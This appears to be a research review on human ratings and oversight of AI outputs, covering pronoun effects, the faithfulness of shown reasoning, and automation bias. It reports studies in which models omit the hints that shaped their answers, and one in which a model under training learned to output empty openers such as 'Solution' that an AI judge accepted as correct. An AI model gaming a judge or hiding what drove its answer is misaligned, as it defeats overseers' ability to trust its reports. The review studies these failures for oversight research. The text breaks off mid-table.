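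DumT also scored higher than the original model on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two answers. But in one of RewardBench's mathematics sections, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A model could do well on that section by penalising "I" without checking the mathematics.

### Length, refusals and pronouns

Raters could favour less human-like answers without disliking a human voice. Longer texts tend to have lower HumT scores, and raters often prefer longer answers. Refusals may also contribute, because they use first-person phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry, but" in answers that people find useless.

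In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show that ratings in PRISM vary with both length and refusals. They analysed 29,347 ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote them. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Answers with one standard deviation more refusal phrases and AI disclaimers, most of which are in the first person, scored 2.14 points lower. Chen and colleagues did not calculate HumT, so it is unclear how much of the 4% gap would remain after adjusting for length and refusals. An experimenter could isolate the pronoun's effect by having raters score the same refusal worded as "I cannot answer that" and as "That question has no reliable answer here".

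In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured pronouns more directly. They had an AI judge mark which answer in each pair used more personal pronouns, then checked how often people had chosen that answer. Their score multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the judge could pick one answer. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means that pronoun use doesn't predict people's choices.

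The score for pronoun use was +0.01 in PRISM and -0.01 in data from Chatbot Arena. People in both datasets showed no tendency to choose or avoid answers with more pronouns, even though Cheng and colleagues found that they preferred less human-like answers. The score was +0.12 in a third dataset, MultiPref, but people there also strongly favoured longer answers, which have room for more pronouns (the scores for verbosity were 0.30 to 0.37). The measure also counts "we" and "you" along with "I", so it could hide an effect of "I" alone. Still, these scores give little reason to think that raters generally reward or punish the first person.

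### Human-likeness and trust

People may trust a human-like system more even if they don't prefer its answers. Inie and colleagues found no such effect for product descriptions. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, varied how the chatbot itself behaved.

In the main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a human name, wrote informally, varied its response time and expressed warmth. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but no more competent or intelligent. In a game with real stakes, people chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount. The results rule out an effect as large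 as 0.2 standard deviations.

This null result is convincing for casual conversation, but the participants were chatting about food and had no answer to check. There may also be differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in some human-like versions and Japanese participants less, though Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. In an earlier study by the same team, 76.2% of 1,100 people said they would like a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. This seems to conflict with the HumT results, perhaps because people want a friendly tone in a chat but a direct answer to a question.

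In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues instructed a chatbot to show three levels of warmth and three of competence. The 58 participants, mostly of student age, rated every combination on seven-point scales. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest increased ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6. The same change in competence increased trust by 2.3 points but had no significant effect on human-likeness. Much of that trust may have been deserved, since the less competent versions presumably gave worse answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviour. Of the kinds of trust it measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence significantly predicted whether people relied on the chatbot (p = 0.04).

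None of these experiments varied "I" by itself, but they suggest that the word would affect trust mainly by making the system seem more capable, not just more human. "I checked the dosage" is probably more likely to have that effect than "I'm so glad you asked."

Raters also often judge conversations that somebody else had. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) studied readers in this position in *COMPANIONSIM*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate 2,240 conversations, most with a chatbot that behaved like a companion, such as by describing its emotions or claiming a relationship with the user. In studies of 628 people in the United States and 3,646 people in four countries, readers liked these chatbots slightly less than neutral ones and were slightly less willing to rely on them for information.

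In the American study, readers trusted a chatbot less when it claimed to think or reason. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust an answer more when the speaker seems to reason, although talking about thinking is different from giving a reason for an answer. Statements such as "I am an AI" also lowered trust, so readers were not objecting only to a machine that pretended to be human. They may have disliked any chatbot that talked about itself instead of the subject. Anthis and colleagues did not test that explanation, and people who read a transcript may react differently from those who had the conversation.

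### Weight without preference

First-person wording could change how much weight raters give a claim without making them prefer that wording overall. Suppose confident answers in impersonal wording win 50% of comparisons, and hedged ones win 46%. If "I" strengthens both certainty and doubt, the first-person versions might win 54% and 42%. When confident and hedged answers are equally common, first-person and impersonal wording each win 48% of the time. Comparing only these overall rates would show no effect, even though "I" had made confident answers, including wrong ones, four percentage points more likely to win.

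Real data would rarely balance so evenly, because hedges are uncommon and many uses of "I" occur in refusals or pleasantries. The near-zero pronoun scores in PRISM and Chatbot Arena therefore fit this account, but they fit equally well with "I" having no effect.

Preference can also differ from reliance. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an AI agent slightly more when it opened with "I'm happy to help!", but some of Cheng's participants preferred answers without such pleasantries. A person who sees one answer may find the opening reassuring, while a rater comparing two may notice that the other gets to the point sooner.

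A direct test would have raters compare four versions of each answer, with the same content but either confident or hedged, and either first-person or impersonal. If "I" adds weight, the gap between confident and hedged answers should be wider in the first person, whichever wording raters prefer. The first-person and impersonal hedges would have to be equally strong, unlike those of Kim and colleagues. Half the answers should be wrong, to show whether the extra weight leads raters to choose more wrong answers.

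## Step-by-step reasoning shown to the reader

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Given the talk-radio question, such a model might write that the person has no car, suggest the kitchen, add "wait, other people use the kitchen", and then choose the bedroom. This text can combine all the cues discussed so far, because it contains reasons and expressions of doubt and often uses "I".

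Step-by-step reasoning also gives readers better grounds than a rationale added after the answer for thinking that the system acted on the reasons it states. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence it, and on hard problems often does, while a rationale written afterward cannot. Reasoning text also looks like an attempt to solve the problem rather than to argue for an answer, since someone who only wanted to persuade would leave out the dead ends.

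TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) quotes researchers who warn that phrases such as "aha!" and "but wait" look like human scratch work but need not serve the same purpose. Products can strengthen the impression of human-like thinking. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes an experiment in which a brain icon combined with statements such as "I believe that the user stated..." made people feel more strongly that a chatbot had behaved as they expected.

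No one seems to have tested whether the same text persuades people more when they think it came before the answer. Researchers have instead compared showing reasoning with showing none. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people who saw only an AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Brief reasoning raised this to 81.3%, and extensive reasoning to 81.7%. The researchers had told these participants that the AI lacked a crucial fact that the participants knew, so the reasoning should not have reassured them much. A rationale shown after the answer might have raised agreement just as much.

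### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge believes is the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on it.

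Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. A rater who scores reasoning text for faithfulness is therefore scoring its plausibility.

An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

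They would also ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Researchers have to measure faithfulness with indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

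### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve school arithmetic problems, and split the reasoning into sentences. They then deleted one sentence and had the model write a later one again. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original. If the meaning changed a lot, the deleted sentence counted as influential. The researchers had turned off randomness in the models' output, so the change had to come from the deletion.

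They put 50 questions based on these results to 80 people. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Pooling their judgements helped only a little, as the most popular choice was right on about 40% of the questions. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's text (38%) than on Qwen's (21%).

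In a problem about running sprints, the influential sentence was "let me break this down step by step". It contains no fact about the sprints and no calculation, so a reader looking for the model's reasons would probably rule it out first.

In another problem, Carla is downloading a file when a forced restart makes her begin again. The target sentence is a question about whether she loses all her progress. Most participants chose the sentence describing the restart, which is the obvious reason for the question, but the influential sentence was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step" and began to calculate how much Carla had downloaded. The model seems to have restored the deleted announcement, and the question about lost progress may simply have come later.

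Deleting a sentence shows whether the next words depend on it, but that may not be what a reader means by a reason. Someone who says that the model raised the question because of the restart probably means that the restart makes the question relevant, and that the question would not have appeared without the restart. The deletion test can miss this because the problem itself still mentions the restart. Facts tend to appear several times in a reasoning text, while a planning remark may appear only once, so the test may favour planning remarks. A test closer to the reader's meaning would remove the restart from the problem and from every sentence that mentions it.

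The objection only partly excuses the participants' mistakes, because the instructions told them to find the sentence whose absence would change the target, and the hint showed part of that change. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot tell from a reasoning text how the model produced it, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons had no influence on the answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the answer directly. At each step of a solution, they had the model finish the problem 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They defined a step's importance as:

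importance = probability of that answer after the step − probability before it

One geometry solution has two steps that mention a possible error, and they look equally important on the page. The first mentions "the problem setup", and the probability did not change. The later one mentions the coordinates of a particular point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test of AI judges, which used solutions from a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. The judges had to find these steps by reading, and even the best judge scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better of the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% in correct ones.

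This measure also misses some necessary steps. If a model would almost always work out a necessary intermediate result, the step that contains the result scores zero, even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know which steps changed the course of a solution. They did not test human readers.

Their results suggest one limit on the experiment with human readers. Solutions to easy problems, including the arithmetic problems that Levy and colleagues used, were less likely to contain any consequential step, while nearly every solution to a competition problem had at least one. People might find consequential steps more easily when the answer depends more on the reasoning, but nobody has tested that.

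### What reasoning text leaves out

A reasoning text can also omit what decided the answer. To test for this, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint.

The step-by-step reasoning a model shows often leaves out what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, which found that they acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an older experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer the model had picked.

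Models may leave some kinds of hint out of their reasoning more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. If that holds elsewhere, omissions will be most common where the answer is right and a rater has little reason to look for them.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that omissions also occur with ordinary prompts that contain no planted hints. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each answer can come with a sensible argument, but together the answers suggest a bias that neither argument mentions. Models that reason at length were generally more faithful but still had the problem.

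*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful even when it omits a hint that influenced the answer. For instance, a hint might draw the model's attention to an option, and the reasoning that follows might still help the model settle on it.

In one small model, a hint usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and added a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The hint raised agreement with the hinted answer from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The reasoning was therefore closer to a rationale added afterwards, even though it appeared before the answer.

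Reasoning text can also explain why a model did something without showing that it was instructed to do something else. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to follow a source even where they might object to its content. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning text included an argument that the source was misinformation, and its answer then departed from the source. A rater who had not seen the instruction would find this reasoning responsible. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it.

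### Whether convincing explanations help people predict a model

If people's ratings even roughly tracked faithfulness, the explanations they liked best should also tell them the most about how the model behaves. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions.

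One question was whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer yes if asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no. The explanation was sensible and its background facts were right, yet it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

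Chen and colleagues score an explanation by its precision:

precision = related questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer ÷ related questions where the explanation supports an inference

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 80%. It was not clearly higher for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it (81.1% versus 83.9% for GPT-4, and 77.3% versus 76.8% for GPT-3.5). Readers would not have benefited from trusting reasoning more on these questions because it came first.

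A score of 80% does not show how much the explanation helped, because people could guess many of the answers from common sense. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation. Bad explanations do lower the score, however. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

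They also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. Among explanations for the same question, plausibility correlated with precision at only 0.01 to 0.02. The raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so they agreed somewhat on what was plausible, but this had almost no relation to how useful an explanation was for prediction. Each precision score was based on a handful of related questions, which would weaken any correlation but probably wouldn't reduce a strong one to almost nothing.

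*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and a different measure of faithfulness. Its plausibility ratings came from GPT-4o, the sample was small, and larger models tended to write better explanations. A rater usually compares two answers to one prompt, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues measured.

### Clear reasoning and useful reasoning

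The reasoning that people find clearest is not always the most useful to a model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on questions about the timing of events, using four kinds of reasoning text: DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, an explanation based on it by GPT-4o-mini, and reasoning generated by a program. The program picked out the relevant facts, so its reasoning was certain to be correct.

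Training on R1's own reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and training on the program's correct reasoning was among the least effective. But the 100 people who rated the texts, 25 for each kind, scored the program's reasoning higher. On questions about clarity and coherence, they gave it between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, and gave R1's reasoning about 3.4.

Bhambri and colleagues say two of these questions measure faithfulness, but raters were judging whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it fitted the facts provided, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. The accuracy results measure how well a text trains another model, so they do not show that clearer reasoning would have made R1 itself less accurate. They do suggest that a developer who chose training examples by how clear raters found them could discard the most useful ones.

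### Empty reasoning openers

Developers often have an AI judge compare a model's answer with a known correct one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model they were training with such a judge had begun to produce little more than openers such as "Solution", which the judge accepted. They then gave a range of judges responses with no content. The table shows how often four of these judges accepted such a response as correct on school arithmetic problems.

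| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 89.0% | 35.9% | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| ":" | 90.8% | 24.4% | 16.9% | 15.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 90.9% | 21.1% | 34.0% | 2.6% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 90.8% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 6.4% |

GPT-4o and o1 accepted the last opener more often than a blank space, perhaps partly because they treated a promise of reasoning as reasoning. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen, which accepted everything about equally, or Claude, which accepted blanks more often than openers.

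Alternatively, the judge may solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the correct answer, and treat that solution as if the response had given it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's instructions, Qwen's average false acceptance rate on these problems fell from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation.

Ordinary checks would not have revealed the fault, because the same Qwen judge agreed closely with people on 500 normal answers (kappa 0.88). The fault was fairly easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, labelled them as wrong, and added them to the data for training a judge. The two judges trained on this data accepted contentless responses at most 5.4% of the time on any of the five test sets. There is no equivalent result for people, and a rater who can see the correct answer would be very unlikely to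 accept a blank space as a response.

### Labelling single steps

Some developers collect a label for each step of a solution instead of one label for the whole answer. They use the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step separately. *StepWiser* (2025) describes early work in which people marked whether each step was correct. In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators also had to repair any wrong step before the model could continue. For *GRACE* (2026), two annotators independently labelled every step against a source text, and another person settled their disagreements.

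People can be good at finding wrong steps. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) inserted single errors into GPT-5's reasoning and showed it to 50 people in six formats. Participants located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% when the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, although more participants chose the plan format as their favourite than any other. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the error-free texts in the plan format, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. But each figure seems to be based on about 25 judgements, so the difference in false alarms may be five cases against two.

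The same participants agreed only weakly on which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits with the results of Levy and colleagues. People seem unable to tell which step mattered, even though they can check whether a step is right.

Even correctness labels can be less accurate when raters already accept the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* reports an experiment in which 800 people read reasoning about moral situations, some of it with omissions, contradictions or invented details. Participants tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with its outcome, even when it was flawed. A confident tone made them scrutinise the reasoning less but hardly changed how much they agreed with it or said they trusted it. A rater who knows that the final answer is right may therefore mark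 a faulty step as correct, especially if it is confidently worded.

Developers can estimate a step's effect instead of relying on readers to judge it, much as Du and colleagues did in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025). Du and colleagues, who describe human labels as high-quality but expensive, had a model continue each solution 16 times from a given step. If 8 of 16 continuations reached the right answer before a step and 14 of 16 after it, the step would have raised the chance of success from 50% to 88%. This method works only where the developer knows the right answer, and it doesn't measure whether the step is correct, since the model may later fix a false step and a true step may not help it reach the answer.

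Instructions for labelling steps therefore need to specify which quality raters should judge. A competent rater can often tell whether a calculation is correct. If the instructions ask which steps were "helpful" or "important", she has to infer from a step's wording how it helped the model, and would probably reward steps that look insightful. She would have little reason to label the two suspected errors in the geometry solution differently, although only one of them changed the outcome.

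## Overseers who check AI work with AI help

Some AI work is too long or too specialised for a person to check unaided, so researchers have begun to give raters an AI assistant that suggests a verdict, points out errors or finds evidence. An *overseer* is anyone who decides whether an AI system's work is correct or acceptable, with or without such help. An AI assistant that is usually right can make overseers more accurate, but they may also adopt its mistakes.

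Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms call this tendency automation bias. People favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. This leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. When a device that warned air-traffic controllers of conflicts failed during a simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked manually.

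People can defer to an output that comes without reasons, so automation bias does not require reason attribution. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people often switched to an answer that was only the name of a country. An overseer may defer to a bare answer because the system has usually been right or because checking is tedious. To find out what an explanation adds, an experimenter has to compare a recommendation that includes the explanation with the same recommendation on its own.

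### What an explanation adds to a recommendation

Many early studies of explanations used an AI system that was far more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it also made them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead picked questions that the AI and unassisted people answered about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

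Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments themselves, for both right and wrong answers.

People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants had good reasons to think for themselves, because they learned after each answer whether they had been right, and those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored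 above 90%, which they could not do by always following the AI.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its explanation did five points better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided and so learned to rely on the AI less.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested how explanations and links to sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. The 308 participants answered difficult questions with help from a language model whose answers came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Sources raised reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and lowered reliance on wrong ones.

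People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation, so they were reading the explanations and not just noticing them. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this result might depend on those three texts. People who saw an explanation, sources or both were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which could lead an overseer to miss problems that the answer does not mention.

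### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system says only that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it draws the path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend does not let a person verify the prediction, even if the list is perfectly faithful. On this view, faithfulness matters for debugging a model but hardly at all for judging a single answer.

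Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where they did, the person and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. This was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the explanation may have contributed nothing, because people did as well with just a recommendation and a confidence score.

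The evidence may fit this pattern less well than it seems to. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable, and the studies' results were already public when they did. They also count a study of Quiz Bowl trivia as a success, although Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed it as a case where the human-AI team did not beat the AI.

Researchers also used mazes to test the idea. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each right answer, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking always leads to the right answer. Checking then raises her expected pay from 40 to 50 cents, so it is worthwhile if she would make the effort for less than 10 cents. If a right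 answer pays only one cent, she gains a fifth of a cent by checking. If it pays 50 cents but the AI is right 98% of the time, she gains one cent, so people have little reason to check an accurate system.

Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong on a fifth of the mazes. Half of the 340 people in the first study saw only the suggestion, and the rest also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), where solving the maze alone took the most work.

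Written directions ("left, up, right") neither reduced nor increased overreliance compared with no explanation. They presumably didn't reduce it because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze. If people took any explanation as a sign of competence, the written directions should have increased overreliance, so this result is evidence against reason attribution, at least for mazes.

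Two further studies support the account. In one, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In the other, 114 people did some mazes for a one-cent bonus and others for a 50-cent bonus, and they overrelied less when the bonus was higher.

These mazes made checking easier because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A language model can defend a wrong answer without making one. A rater without medical training, for example, has no similar visible sign of error to look for in a claim about how fast the kidneys clear a drug.

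### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

An assistant can offer evidence instead of an explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify from Wikipedia. One group had no help. The other groups saw Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

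| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read explanations did worse than chance.

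Their deference was still reasonable, since someone who accepted every verdict would have been right about 78% of the time, more often than these participants were. They could also somewhat tell good explanations from bad ones, rejecting 35% of the wrong ones and 13% of the right ones. They most often caught errors by noticing a contradiction. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, and then gave details confirming both.

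Showing people arguments on both sides removed much of the overreliance, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could often write a convincing case for the wrong side by inventing a fact. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it said he ranked third in all-time wins, when he was actually fifth.

The experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw ChatGPT's verdict alone. Participants may have deferred to the verdict and ignored the explanations.

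Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did include that comparison in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In a realistic oversight task, paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with only 60.5% for the AI. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

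The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

Search results with quotations worked best. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, raters did about as well as they did without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

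The verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy when it was wrong, so the reasoning may have made wrong verdicts more persuasive. However, adding a confidence score without any reasoning also produced significant overreliance, so raters may have responded to anything that made the verdict look better founded. The researchers compared each group with unaided raters, which does not show that raters relied more on a verdict with reasoning than on a verdict alone.

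In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Search results and quotations, which had been the best form of help, no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help. The best overall result, 91.3%, came from combining the AI's ratings with those of people who saw its evidence. Many of these people could have taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may be due to experience.

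### Critics and candidate answers

OpenAI's CriticGPT looked for mistakes instead of recommending a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train language models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

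The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. In Fok and Weld's terms, a critique is useful because it points the reviewer to a specific line she can check. It does not help her with bugs the critic missed, and she may look for those less carefully once she has the critic's list.

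Two studies from 2026 gave raters several possible answers instead of one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for questions where the model's confidence was low. On 122 test questions, a majority vote of raters was right 38.3% of the time with this help and 28.4% without it. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

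Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but overreliance should lower accuracy when the model is wrong, and accuracy did not fall here. The suggestions just did little to help raters on those questions. Their stronger evidence for overreliance is that raters tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Some annotation projects, such as *WhoSaidIt* (2026), show annotators a model's output only after they have made a first judgement.

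In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of deference. Their raters worked on 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. When they had AI help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so raters did not know which one the model favoured.

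Overall accuracy hardly changed: by majority vote of three, raters were right on 62.5% of items unaided and 61.7% with the candidates. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, where an overseer is most useful, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the other items it rose by 7.3 points. Unaided raters could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items, but with its help they could have corrected it on only about 7%. They also became worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 81.2%.

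When Sonnet favoured a wrong answer and the list also contained the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% on a test about values. They saw no verdict, so they can't have been deferring to one. The favoured answer may have come with the best argument, and Palta and colleagues found that arguments can make wrong answers seem more plausible. People and models may also tend to choose the same wrong answers, since unaided raters already got most of these items wrong.

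Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the help caused the changes. For some factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it assisted raters. On one such set, raters' accuracy fell by 26.3 points with help. Worse suggestions could explain part of that fall without any bias in the raters.

### Why overseers defer

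Overreliance could have at least three causes. An overseer may infer from a system's explanation that the system is competent (reason attribution), she may want to save effort, or she may rationally trust a system that is right more often than she is. Each cause would produce a different pattern of accepting wrong outputs.

| Explanation | Time pressure | Higher pay for right answers | Expertise |
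|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred competence | More acceptance, if people need time to correct a first impression | Little change, if the inference is automatic | Less acceptance of bad reasons in the expert's own field |
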